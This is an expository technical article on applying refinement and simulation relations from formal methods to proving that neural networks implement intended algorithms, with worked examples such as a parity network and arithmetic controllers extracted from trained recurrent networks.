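# Verifying that a neural network implements an intended algorithm: refinement and simulation relations applied to learned systems

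## What refinement is, and what it would mean for a neural network

Refinement is a relation between two descriptions of a system, an abstract specification of what the system should do and a concrete implementation that runs. The implementation refines the specification when the specification allows every observable behaviour of the implementation. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs mathematically, has used this idea since the early 1970s, mostly on handwritten software. For a neural network, the specification would be the algorithm someone intends it to carry out, and the implementation would be the network itself.

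De Roever (2003), in *Data Refinement*, takes the definition from Gardiner and Morgan and specifies what "observable" means. For ordinary sequential programs, an observer can see only the states in which a run starts and ends. Write ⟦S⟧ for the set of all such pairs of states that a program S can produce. Then S refines T exactly when ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦T⟧. Whatever happens in between, including how the program stores its data, is not observable.

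### A set kept as a sorted list

Suppose a program has to store a collection of whole numbers, add and remove members, and check whether a given number is in it. Mathematically, the collection is a set. The programmer stores it as a list in ascending order without repeats, so the set {1, 5} becomes [1, 5]. To add 3, the list routine skips 1 and inserts 3 before 5, giving [1, 3, 5]. Keeping the list in order makes lookup faster, because a search for 2 can stop when it reaches 3.

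How would one prove that the list does the job of the set? Haftmann, Krauss and colleagues, in *Data Refinement in Isabelle/HOL*, describe the standard recipe for sets stored as lists, in a system for writing machine-checked proofs. It starts with an abstraction function, Abs, which sends each list to the set it stands for: Abs([1, 2]) = {1, 2}. Next comes an invariant, a condition that every list built by the program satisfies (here, ascending order and no repeats). Finally, each operation f on sets and its list routine f′ must satisfy

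f(Abs(x)) = Abs(f′(x))

for every list x that meets the invariant. Translating to a set and then adding 3 has to give the same result as adding 3 to the list and then translating.

The equation can fail on lists that violate the invariant. For example, a removal routine that deletes only the first copy of a number is correct on lists without repeats, but on [3, 3, 5] it would leave a 3 behind. So the proof must also show that every routine preserves the invariant. Otherwise, the next operation may start from a list on which its equation fails.

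Refinement is also one-directional, because a specification may leave choices open. In an example of de Roever's, a program adds a number x to the set {5} and then returns any member of the set. The list version appends x to the end of a list and returns the first element, which is always 5. Since the specification allows either 5 or x, the list version refines the set version. If x differs from 5, the set version does not refine the list version, because it may return x.

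A replacement of this kind should make no observable difference to any program that uses the operations. There are infinitely many such programs, so we can't check them one by one. Instead, we can define a simulation relation, which pairs abstract states with concrete states, and check once for each operation that it preserves this pairing.

### Milner and Hoare

The computer scientist Robin Milner set out the idea in a handwritten memo of 1970, which decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) partly transcribes. He observed that programmers often pick an unnatural representation of their data for speed but keep thinking in terms of the natural one. They therefore know a mapping between the two, even if they never write it down. Milner wanted to make this mapping explicit so that one could prove that the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written". The real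 program is then correct if the ideal one is.

The published version, Milner's *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), came a year later and treated two programs as equivalent when each simulates the other. Equivalent programs may represent their data and control the order of their steps differently, and what they share approximates the algorithm they both express. So from the start, the method was meant both to establish correctness and to define when two programs implement the same algorithm.

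Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, presented the approach as a way to simplify correctness proofs. He cited the Stanford report version of Milner's 1971 paper and modestly described his own paper as little more than a belated formalisation of the work in its reference list. The same idea now underlies industrial verification, such as the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel.

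### What a network computes, and who wrote it

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple fixed function to the results. A layer therefore turns x into g(Ax + b), where A holds the weights and b the constants. One common g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations, and they are the next layer's input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input. A refinement argument would treat the activations as the machine's state and each layer as a step.

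Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, prints two tiny networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂ for all real numbers. Anyone can read the method off the weights: take the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does, and add x₂ back. The second network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. On the inputs (3, 2) it returns 3.049, on (4, 9) it returns 9.026, and on (4, 93) it returns 92.79. It looks like a slightly sloppy maximum, but nothing in the weights announces that.

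Trained networks resemble the second example, with millions of weights or far more. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view of them as programs that "emerge from data via training", used where people have examples of the right answers but no general algorithm. Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). This is a serious problem for refinement. Milner could assume that somebody knew the mapping from real data to ideal data, because a programmer had chosen the representation. Nobody chose a trained network's representation, so somebody has to discover the mapping afterwards, if there is one.

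The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, divide the work into finding the smallest part of the network that drives a behaviour (a circuit) and attaching an algorithm to its pieces. Unlike a summary of inputs and outputs, the resulting mechanistic interpretation assigns the algorithm's intermediate quantities and steps to particular places in the network, and it can be wrong about those places even when the outputs match.

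The network may also learn an algorithm that nobody expected. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might use simple carries, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Causal abstraction is one candidate for defining when such an account is correct. It relies on a translation of the network's states into the algorithm's states, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls an abstraction map. This map is closely related to the function Abs that turned lists into sets.

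### Three questions about a network

Someone who wants to rely on a network can ask whether its outputs are correct on the inputs tested so far, whether they are correct on every input in a stated domain, and whether the network computes them using the intended algorithm.

Testing checks a network only on the inputs tried, while verification aims to prove that the output f(x) has a required property for every x in a set X. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifiers usually search for an input that breaks the property; if they can show that none exists, they have proved that the property holds.

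Bollig's second network shows that passing tests can leave large errors undetected. On the three pairs given above, its output rounds to the correct whole number. But the network cannot return anything below 0.07, because its output is a constant of 0.07 plus a positively weighted sum of ReLU values, which are never negative. For the inputs −3 and −2 it returns 0.07, where the right answer is −2. It also fails on inputs that aren't negative, returning 107.9 for 100 and 0.

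Verification needs a domain and a property, and both can be hard to write down. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, so people use small regions around the training examples instead. Properties can be just as hard to define. Bollig remarks that if we could define exactly which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need the network. Some tasks, such as taking a maximum or sorting a list, are easy to specify. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, engineers wrote down nine properties, one of which forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property rules out some outputs in some situations, but it doesn't determine the output in every situation as an algorithm would.

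Even if a network gave the correct output for every input in the domain, that would not show which algorithm it uses. Sun and Toneva devised six procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and inspect the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They built each procedure into a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy does not distinguish the sorting networks from the counting ones. Comparing their internal activations did distinguish them. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting procedures.

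The classical definition has a gap when only starting and final states are observable. A perfect sorter and a perfect counter then refine each other, so refinement answers the question about the domain but not the one about method. The usual proof of refinement pairs up intermediate states and checks them step by step, so it contains information about how the implementation works that the conclusion leaves out. For neural networks, that information may be more interesting than the conclusion.

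Knowing a network's method matters for safety because hardly anyone has a proof that the outputs are right on every input the network will ever receive. With such a proof, knowing the method would add nothing to that assurance. Besides the trouble with domains and properties, the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and specifications, and the computation needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, people have a proof about small regions of the input space, or a set of tests, and two networks can agree on all the tests and differ elsewhere.

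Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured one version of this. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points between networks. For each network, they then ran a verifier on 100 test images to try to prove that changing each pixel by up to a small fixed amount would not alter the answer. At one size of change, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Some of that spread may come from the verifier, which was limited to five minutes per image, and a failed proof does not show that the network would answer wrongly. Still, the networks clearly differ a good deal on inputs close to the test images, despite their nearly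 identical test accuracy.

A network can also pass tests by using the wrong method. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. This method works on photographs of catches but fails on photographs of fish in water, where there are no fingers. Someone who knew the method could have predicted that failure without collecting any underwater pictures.

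There is some evidence that the inside of a network predicts its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs more generally. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored 48 image classifiers by how consistent each class's circuit is across picture styles and how distinct it is from the circuits for other classes. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure that compares activations. This is encouraging, but the result is a correlation on image benchmarks, and Banerjee and colleagues test the assumed link between score and accuracy empirically without proving it. They also compare circuits only with each other, not with an intended algorithm.

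### Another meaning of "refinement"

The verification literature also uses "refinement" in a different sense, in the phrase "abstraction refinement", where it means making a simplified network more detailed. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes a way to prove that a large network's output never exceeds some bound. The method merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's on every input, so if the smaller network stays within the bound, the original does too. If the smaller network exceeds the bound on an input where the original does not, the simplification was too coarse, and the method refines it by splitting a merged neuron in two and repeats the check.

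In that usage, both objects are networks, and no intended algorithm is involved. The two ideas probably share vocabulary because both involve reasoning from a simple object to a complicated one. Programming-language researchers have a third use, the "refinement type", which is a data type narrowed by a condition. From here on, refinement means the relation between a network and the algorithm it should implement.

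### What the proof can no longer take for granted

The proof about sorted lists required exact equality for each operation, which is a condition that sets of whole numbers can meet. A network's activations are vectors of real numbers, and a trained network will almost never match the algorithm's values exactly. Bollig's second network, for example, returns 3.049 for 3. Treating only the rounded output as observable would allow for small errors at the end, but it would not control errors inside the network, where a mismatch after one layer becomes part of the input to the next and may shrink or grow. The equation therefore has to be replaced by a statement with a tolerance, and the proof has to establish how that tolerance changes over many steps.

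The invariant and the abstraction function were also conveniences of working with a designed program. A programmer decided that the lists would be sorted and wrote every routine to keep them sorted. Training does not guarantee a comparable invariant for activations, and the map from activations to the algorithm's variables is a hypothesis that researchers form afterward. Sun and Toneva warn that finding an alignment between a network and a proposed algorithm does not guarantee that the network implements it. It remains open which parts of a refinement proof still hold when states are real vectors, matches are inexact and nobody designed the system, and how strong a guarantee those parts can support.

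## Matching two machines step by step: the exact simulation argument

A simulation relation reduces a refinement claim, which covers every run of a system, to a few conditions on single steps. Lynch and Vaandrager's *Forward and Backward Simulations* (1995) sets out the main versions of the technique for automata, which are machines with a set of states, one or more start states and a list of permitted steps between states.

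### Start, step and output

Let the implementation be a machine that reads one input symbol at a time, moves to a new state and shows an output. The specification is a machine of the same kind, except that it may permit several different moves on the same input. A forward simulation is a relation R between implementation states c and specification states a that meets three conditions:

1. Start: R pairs every start state of the implementation with some start state of the specification.
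2. Step: if R pairs c with a, and the implementation moves from c to c′ on input x, then the specification can move from a on the same input to some state a′ that R pairs with c′.
3. Output: if R pairs c with a, then c and a show the same output.

Lynch and Vaandrager need only the first two, because in their automata everything visible is a label on a step, and matching steps must carry the same labels.

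We prove by induction that these conditions imply refinement. Take any run of the implementation, with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and states c₀, …, cₙ. By the start condition, there is a specification start state a₀ that R pairs with c₀. Suppose we have built a specification run a₀, …, aₜ on the first t inputs, and R pairs cₜ with aₜ. When the implementation moves from cₜ to cₜ₊₁ on the next input, the step condition lets the specification move from aₜ to some aₜ₊₁ on the same input, with R pairing cₜ₊₁ with aₜ₊₁. Repeating this gives a specification run for the whole input, and by the output condition it has the same outputs as the implementation's run. So the specification allows every observable behaviour of the implementation. The construction never revises an earlier choice, so it also works for infinite runs.

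As with the invariant for sorted lists, the step condition only has to hold for states that the implementation can reach. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives the example of a program that outputs the average of the integers it has received. The program stores the list of integers, while the specification stores only their count and sum. The step condition fails for a list that contains "ready", the marker the program uses while it waits for input, because the sum of such a list is undefined. So the proof must first show that no run produces such a list.

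### Time steps and layers

To apply the argument to a neural network, we have to decide what a step is. In a recurrent network, a step is the processing of one item in a sequence (in text, a token, which is a word or part of a word). The network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The same weights process every item, so the step condition concerns a single function, and proving it once covers sequences of every length.

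A feed-forward network has no such loop. Its natural step is a layer or a block of layers, and each layer has its own weights, so the step condition becomes a separate claim for each layer and the induction stops at the last one. The relation may also change from layer to layer, because the activations of the third layer need not encode the same variables as those of the seventh.

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, gives a complete proof of this layer-by-layer kind. The aim there is to shrink a network without changing its output, so the "specification" is a smaller network rather than an algorithm. Two neurons in a layer can merge if they have the same constant and the same activation function, and if they receive the same total weight from each merged group in the layer before. In Prabhakar's example, one neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from a group and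 another receives 2 and 2, so both totals are 4. Write Nᵢ for layer i of the original network, Mᵢ for layer i of the merged one, and α for the map that replaces each group of neurons by their common value. Prabhakar proves that

α(Nᵢ(v)) = Mᵢ(α(v))

whenever v gives equal values to all neurons in the same group, and that each layer preserves this equality within groups. This is the same pattern as the equation and the invariant for sorted lists, with a layer in place of a list operation. Induction over the layers extends the result to the whole network.

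Some networks fall between the recurrent and feed-forward cases. *A Constructive Framework for Nondeterministic Automata via Time-Shared, Depth-Unrolled Feedforward Networks* (2025) describes feed-forward networks that reuse the same weights at successive depths, so the number of weights does not depend on input length. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) gives a related construction, with a proof that closely follows the three conditions. The network's state is a binary vector that marks which automaton states are active. The proof shows that the initial vector marks the right states, that each update marks the right states after one more symbol, and that the output correctly checks whether any accepting state is active.

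The steps of the two machines don't have to match one to one. A network might use three layers for one step of the algorithm, or do several steps in one layer. Lynch and Vaandrager allow a single implementation step to match a sequence of specification steps, or none, as long as the visible part is the same. A layer that only prepares values for the next one would typically match no step.

### A network that tracks parity

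Suppose the task is to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. The specification has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, stays where it is on input 0 and switches on input 1. It outputs 0 in Even and 1 in Odd.

The network keeps one number h, which starts at 0 and is also its output. On input x it replaces h with |h − x|. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this, because

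|h − x| = ReLU(h − x) + ReLU(x − h).

If h is at least x, the first unit returns the difference and the second returns zero. Otherwise, it is the other way round.

Let R pair h = 0 with Even and h = 1 with Odd, and leave all other values of h unpaired. The start condition holds because the network starts at 0 and the specification starts in Even. The output condition holds because h is 0 in the first pair and 1 in the second. For the step condition, there are two pairs and two possible inputs, which makes four cases:

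| h | Specification state | x | ReLU(h − x) | ReLU(x − h) | New h | New specification state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Even |
| 0 | Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 1 | Odd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Odd |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Even |

In every row, R pairs the new h with the new specification state, so by the induction above, the network reports the correct parity for every string, regardless of length. On the string 1011, for example, h starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 1, which is correct because the string contains an odd number of ones.

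These four checks cover infinitely many strings, whereas testing every string of up to 20 symbols would take about two million runs and leave longer strings untested. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. R does not cover the case where h is 0.1 instead of 0, so the proof does not show what such errors do over a long string.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026) combines finite checks and induction in the same way for learned systems. A program checks a finite list of transitions, and a mathematical argument, which GPT-6 Astra generated and the researchers verified, extends the result to inputs of any length. The proof is about a controller the researchers extracted from the trained network. Applying the result to the network itself requires further assumptions, which finite experiments alone do not establish. The parity example had no such gap, because the relation was about the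 network's own number h.

### When the specification chooses too early

Forward simulation can fail even though refinement holds. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) gives the example of a system that displays ten arbitrary values in sequence. The specification picks all ten before displaying the first, while the implementation picks each value as it displays it. An observer can't tell the two apart. But after the first display, a forward simulation has to pair the implementation's state with a specification state that already holds all ten values. If the implementation then displays a value different from the one the specification holds, the specification has no matching move.

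A backward simulation solves this problem by building the matching run from its end. It pairs every implementation state with at least one specification state, and it pairs implementation start states only with specification start states. The step condition runs in reverse. If the implementation moves from c to c′, then for every a′ paired with c′ there must be some a, paired with c, from which the specification can move to a′. Outputs must match as before.

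In the display example, suppose the values are digits and the specification starts with its ten digits in store, removing each one as it displays it. The relation pairs an implementation state that has k digits still to come with every specification state that shows the same thing and has any k digits in store. Suppose the implementation now displays a 7. Any specification state paired with the result shows a 7 and has k − 1 digits in store. It could have come from a state that showed the implementation's previous digit and had the 7 in store ahead of those k − 1 digits. The relation pairs that earlier state with the implementation's previous state, so the condition holds.

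A run can be built backwards only from its last state, and endless runs have none. To cover these, Lynch and Vaandrager also require the relation to pair each implementation state with only finitely many specification states. Here each implementation state is paired with 10ᵏ specification states, so the display meets the requirement.

Abadi and Lamport used functions instead of relations. A refinement mapping sends each implementation state to one specification state. It leaves the visible part of the state unchanged, sends start states to start states, and sends each step either to a permitted step or to no change. A fourth condition covers liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens, and applies to whole runs rather than single steps. An abstraction map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables is a candidate refinement mapping.

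A simulation relation can exist even when no function maps implementation states to specification states. In a version of Lamport and Merz's averaging program with the roles swapped, the implementation stores the count and the sum, and the specification stores the whole list of inputs. After the inputs 3 and −2, the implementation holds a count of 2 and a sum of 1, and no function can recover the list from those two numbers. The solution is to add a history variable, which records the past without affecting what the implementation does. If it records the inputs, the mapping can read the list from it.

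A prophecy variable is the counterpart for the future. In the display example, it would hold a guess at the digits still to come, and the implementation could only make moves that agree with the guess. This rules out no visible behaviour, because some guess is right for each one. In his notes on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport credits Jim Saxe with the simple example that showed history variables were not enough. Lynch and Vaandrager later proved that a forward simulation is equivalent to a history variable plus a refinement mapping, and a backward simulation to a prophecy variable plus a refinement mapping.

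Are these additions always enough? Abadi and Lamport's completeness theorem gives a positive answer under three conditions. If the implementation refines the specification, then one can add a history variable and a prophecy variable to the implementation so that a refinement mapping exists, provided that:

- the implementation is machine closed, which means that its liveness requirements do not rule out any finite run that its step rules permit;
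- the specification has finite invisible nondeterminism, which means that any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for what happened internally;
- the specification is internally continuous, which means that whenever it forbids a complete run, one can tell from the visible part of the run together with some finite portion of the whole.

If neither the network nor the algorithm has liveness requirements, the first and third conditions hold automatically, and only the finiteness condition needs to be checked.

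Prophecy variables of the original type proved very hard to use in practice. Lamport and Merz say they never managed to define one for a realistic example, and they propose an easier type that predicts which of several actions will come next. Verifying a network will rarely require either type, because forward simulation is enough when the network and the algorithm are both deterministic. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling is deterministic, and so are most algorithms that one would want it to implement.

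### One direction or both

A bisimulation is a single relation that is a forward simulation in both directions, so each machine can match every step of the other and the resulting states are again related. Prabhakar uses bisimulation because the merged network is supposed to replace the original, so the two must compute the same function.

Refinement is a weaker requirement than bisimulation because it is one-directional. If an algorithm may return any member of a set, a network that always returns the smallest member refines the algorithm but is not bisimilar to it, because the network never returns the other members.

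Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, use a one-way simulation to prove that a robot will not hit obstacles. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner, and a ReLU network turns the measurements into movements. They divide the robot's continuous state space into finitely many regions, each of which becomes one abstract state. The abstract system initially allows moves between all regions, and a solver removes those it can prove impossible. If no abstract run from a region reaches an obstacle, no real run from there does either. Because the simulation holds in only one direction, the abstract system may still contain moves that the robot never makes. These moves can make the method less precise by preventing it from certifying a safe starting point, but the method remains sound because they can't lead it to certify an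 unsafe one.

A simulation is also a bisimulation when both machines are deterministic and accept every input. If the specification moves from a to a′ on some input, the network also has a move on that input, and by the step condition the specification can match it. Since the specification can move only to a′, the new states are in the relation. The parity relation is therefore a bisimulation without any extra checking.

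### Why some relation always exists

A forward simulation guarantees correct behaviour, and Lynch and Vaandrager prove a converse for deterministic specifications. If such a specification allows every finite behaviour of the implementation, then a forward simulation exists. It pairs implementation state c with specification state a whenever some history of inputs and outputs leads the implementation to c and the specification to a.

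The start condition holds because the empty history leads to both start states. For the step condition, suppose a history w leads the implementation to c and the specification to a, and the implementation moves from c to c′ on input x. The longer history, w followed by this step, is a behaviour of the implementation, so the specification allows it too. The specification is deterministic, so after w it can only be in a, and its run must continue from a to some state a′. The longer history leads to both c′ and a′, so the relation pairs them. The outputs match because the behaviours match. If the specification were not deterministic, w might also lead to a different state, and the longer run might pass through that state instead of a, as in the example of the ten displayed values.

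So for a deterministic algorithm, the existence of a simulation relation from the network to the algorithm shows only that the network behaves as the algorithm does, not that it works in the same way. For example, a machine could handle the parity task by storing the entire string and counting the ones whenever it has to produce an output. It never keeps a running parity, yet a valid simulation relation pairs the stored string 1011 with Odd, 11 with Even, and so on for every possible string.

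Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) find the same freedom in *AI in a vat*, which studies what internal state a simulated environment for testing AI agents needs in order to respond to an agent's actions as the real world would. Many different internal models produce the same responses. One that always works is the complete record of past actions and outcomes. They show that every model whose state an agent could calculate in real time reduces, by a bisimulation, to one canonical model. A bisimulation with the canonical model therefore doesn't identify which of these models we have.

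Lamport and Merz give a similar warning about the proof method. They describe a later completeness theorem that needs none of Abadi and Lamport's three conditions, because it allows an auxiliary constant to encode an entire run. But they write that such a proof only puts a "state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". The technique was meant to let us reason about one step at a time, and we lose that advantage if the relation refers to whole histories. The general existence result doesn't help verify a network either, because we would need to know that the behaviours match before we could use it.

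A relation that someone has written down and checked is more useful. The parity relation has two pairs, and with it four calculations were enough to give a guarantee for all strings. It probably also explains the network in a way that the infinite relation for the string-storing machine does not, but nothing in the definition of simulation supports this distinction. To find out which state the infinite relation assigns to a stored string, one has to count the ones, which is the computation the machine has not yet done. A definition that excludes such cases has to restrict the relation somehow.

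### Asking for more than behaviour

One option is to make intermediate values observable. Abadi and Lamport divide a state into an external part and an internal part, and a refinement mapping must leave the external part unchanged. Moving a variable to the external part therefore fixes where it is. For parity, the specification could require a particular unit to hold the running parity of the ones, 0 or 1, after every symbol. The string-storing machine has no such unit and fails, even though its outputs are correct. Requiring the running parity as an additional output would not be enough, because the machine could recount the ones in its stored string each time.

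This demand only makes sense with a rule for interpreting the unit. Abadi and Lamport mention a register that one description initialises to −3 and another to a string of bits. We can't tell whether the second implements the first without knowing how the bits represent integers. For a trained network, the abstraction map has to supply this rule.

Another option is to fix the relation before checking it. The claim that a particular R is a simulation relation is stronger than the claim that some simulation relation exists, because it can be false even when the behaviour is correct. In the parity example, a network that stores 1 for even and 0 for odd, then reverses the value at the output, would violate the relation while giving all the right answers. This failure shows only that the encoding was unexpected, and one might reasonably allow for either encoding in advance. It is difficult to decide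 how much freedom to allow, since a sufficiently flexible map brings back the original problem.

Even a simple relation, fixed in advance, can pick out a unit that has no effect on the output. Suppose a network has two numbers, h and g. Both start at 0 and follow the parity update, and the output is g. The relation pairs h = 0 with Even and h = 1 with Odd, whatever g is. In every state the network reaches, h equals g, so all three conditions hold, even though deleting h would not change any output.

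The proof depends on the invariant h = g. If the conditions also had to hold in states that the network never reaches on its own, such as h = 0 with g = 1, the output condition would fail, because the relation pairs that state with Even but the output is 1. Ignoring unreachable states was harmless for sorted lists, where the only aim was correct behaviour, but those states matter for a claim about how a network produces its answers. Observing what the network does in them requires changing its activations directly.

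## Networks for which an exact match has been proved

The exact simulation proof for the parity network, which is tiny and has hand-chosen weights, took four calculations. Researchers have also completed exact proofs for larger networks and for machines extracted from trained networks. In each case the states stay discrete, or close enough to discrete that small errors cannot change the result.

### Controllers trained on worked examples

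In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion trained small recurrent networks to do arithmetic on a grid of symbols, as a child does on squared paper. At each step the network, called the controller, reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell. The grid has no edge, so a controller with fixed memory can work on numbers of any length.

The memory is a list of numbers h, and each symbol x has three tables of weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. When the controller reads x, it writes the symbol with the highest score in B[x]h, makes the move with the highest score in C[x]h, and replaces h with A[x]h.

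For each task, the researchers wrote an expert program by hand and trained the controller on records of what the expert read, wrote and did next, but not of its internal states. Gold proved in 1967 that examples of inputs and outputs alone are not enough to identify every computable function, and records of the intermediate steps avoid that limit. They also help with verification by making those steps observable. A controller that reproduces the whole record carries out the same recorded steps as the expert, in addition to reaching the same answer.

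| Task | Training records | Longest numbers or inputs in training | Longest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Running other programs | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

Not every training run succeeded, but in those that did, the controllers matched the expert at every step. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of nines, for example, takes 50,070,010 steps.

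The last row describes a universal controller with 4,335 parameters. It reads a description of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) and that machine's input from the grid, then carries out the machine's steps. The training records came from five machines. The controller then ran ten machines, including five that were not in the training records, without any change to its weights.

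Fifty million correct steps do not prove that a controller is right on longer inputs. The researchers constructed faulty controllers that match the expert on every addition or multiplication within the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of grid controllers, an input length below which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. A proof therefore has to use the structure of the particular controller. In principle the controller has finitely many states, since a computer stores each number in 32 bits, but 15 such numbers allow nearly 2⁴⁸⁰ states.

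To extract a smaller machine, the researchers ran the trained controller on sample inputs, recorded its values of h and grouped those that lay within a distance ε of each other. They halved ε and started again if values in the same group led to different actions on the same symbol. For binary addition, this gave a machine with 22 states, twice as many as the expert has. Their other method applies to a variant of the controller whose weights are probabilities. They continued training it with a penalty that pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, then kept only the most probable choice. This gave a machine with 17 states for the same task.

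Eight proofs show that the extracted machines match the expert on inputs of every length. Five are for machines from the first method and three are for machines from the second, and together they cover all the tasks in the table.

### How the proof handles a carry

The binary addition expert starts with two numbers separated by a plus sign. It takes the digits of the right-hand number one at a time, starting from the right. A marker in the row below shows which column of the left-hand number the digit belongs to. The expert adds the digit there, carries to the left if needed, and moves the marker one column left. The invariant is that after k digits, the left-hand number equals its original value plus the value of those k digits.

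The proof divides this work into 27 phases, such as scanning towards the plus sign or passing on a carry. For each phase, it lists the symbols the expert can read and pairs the expert's state with one or more states of the extracted machine, which makes 28 pairs for the 22-state machine. The step condition then becomes 50 checks, one for each pair and possible symbol. In each check, both machines must write the same symbol and make the same move, and their new states must form a pair in the next phase.

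Suppose the machines are adding 1 to 11, which is three in binary. They have added 1 to the right-hand digit, written 0 and moved left with a carry. The expert is now in its state 6 and the extracted machine in its state 18. Three symbols are possible:

| Symbol read | Both write | Both move | Expert's next state | Extracted machine's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | down | 7 | 19 |
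| blank | 1 | down | 7 | 20 |

In the example, both machines read 1, write 0 and move left again. They reach the blank beyond the end of the number and write 1, which leaves 100, the correct answer. In the next phase, the extracted machine has two states, 19 and 20, where the expert has only state 7, and the relation pairs 7 with both. The cell below is always blank at this point, and on a blank the extracted machine goes from either state to 20 while the expert stays in 7, so their states remain paired.

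The extracted machine's table has no entry for a plus sign in state 18 because none of the sample runs reached that case. The invariant shows that no valid addition reaches it either, so the missing entry does not affect valid additions.

Each state of the 22-state machine is paired with only one expert state, so this relation is a function. In the 17-state machine, state 4 is paired with one expert state while the expert scans the number and with another while it transports a 1 to the marker. The machine does the same thing on a blank in both situations, and the next cell then distinguishes them, since it holds a digit after a scan and a blank during transport. Some of the information that the expert keeps in its state is therefore on the grid, and an abstraction map defined only on the controller's state would fail for this machine even though it provably follows the algorithm.

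### From the extracted machine to the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted machines. To apply one of them to the trained network, *Differentiable Exact Learning* needs an additional assumption for each extraction method.

The grouping method relies on the assumption that no further run of the network on a valid input would change the extracted machine. The evidence is how long the machine stayed the same as samples were added. It stopped changing at the fourth of 100 samples for binary addition, the 23rd of 100 for the universal controller, and the 1,870th of 2,000 for decimal multiplication. Most of the multiplication inputs had been chosen to cover the procedure's cases, and the final 130 without a change are weak evidence for a claim about infinitely many inputs.

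For the probability method, each state of the extracted machine corresponds to an ideal list h with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Let ε bound the total difference between the network's actual h and the ideal one, and let ρ bound the rounding error in each score. Let μ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over its rivals when h is ideal. Because the weights lie between 0 and 1, an error of ε in h can reduce that lead by at most ε, and rounding can reduce it by another 2ρ. So if

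μ > ε + 2ρ,

the network always chooses the correct action. The grid then stays the same for both machines, so the next symbol does too, and the induction goes through.

The difficulty is that ε has to hold at every step, however long the run. After the additional training, the largest probability in each column of the arithmetic controllers' tables was within about 10⁻⁷ of 1. If losses of 10⁻⁷ per step simply added up, they would reach 1 after ten million steps, and the longest addition takes fifty million. The researchers say that the sharpness of individual weights does not prove the bound, which they leave as an assumption.

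### Weights written from a specification

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves its results directly about the running network, rather than about a machine extracted from it. In the main study, the language model Claude reads a specification in plain English and writes a short Python program that sets every weight of a small network, without any training.

Of the 15 networks, 12 are exact on every input in a stated domain. They include a chess network that detects check, a Sudoku checker and a network that reads Roman numerals. Another of the 12, the day-of-week network, was a day off for every date until a constant was corrected from 4 to 5. The 13th network computes income tax to within $1.90. The last two estimate a message or a direction of motion from noisy data, so they have no exact answer to match.

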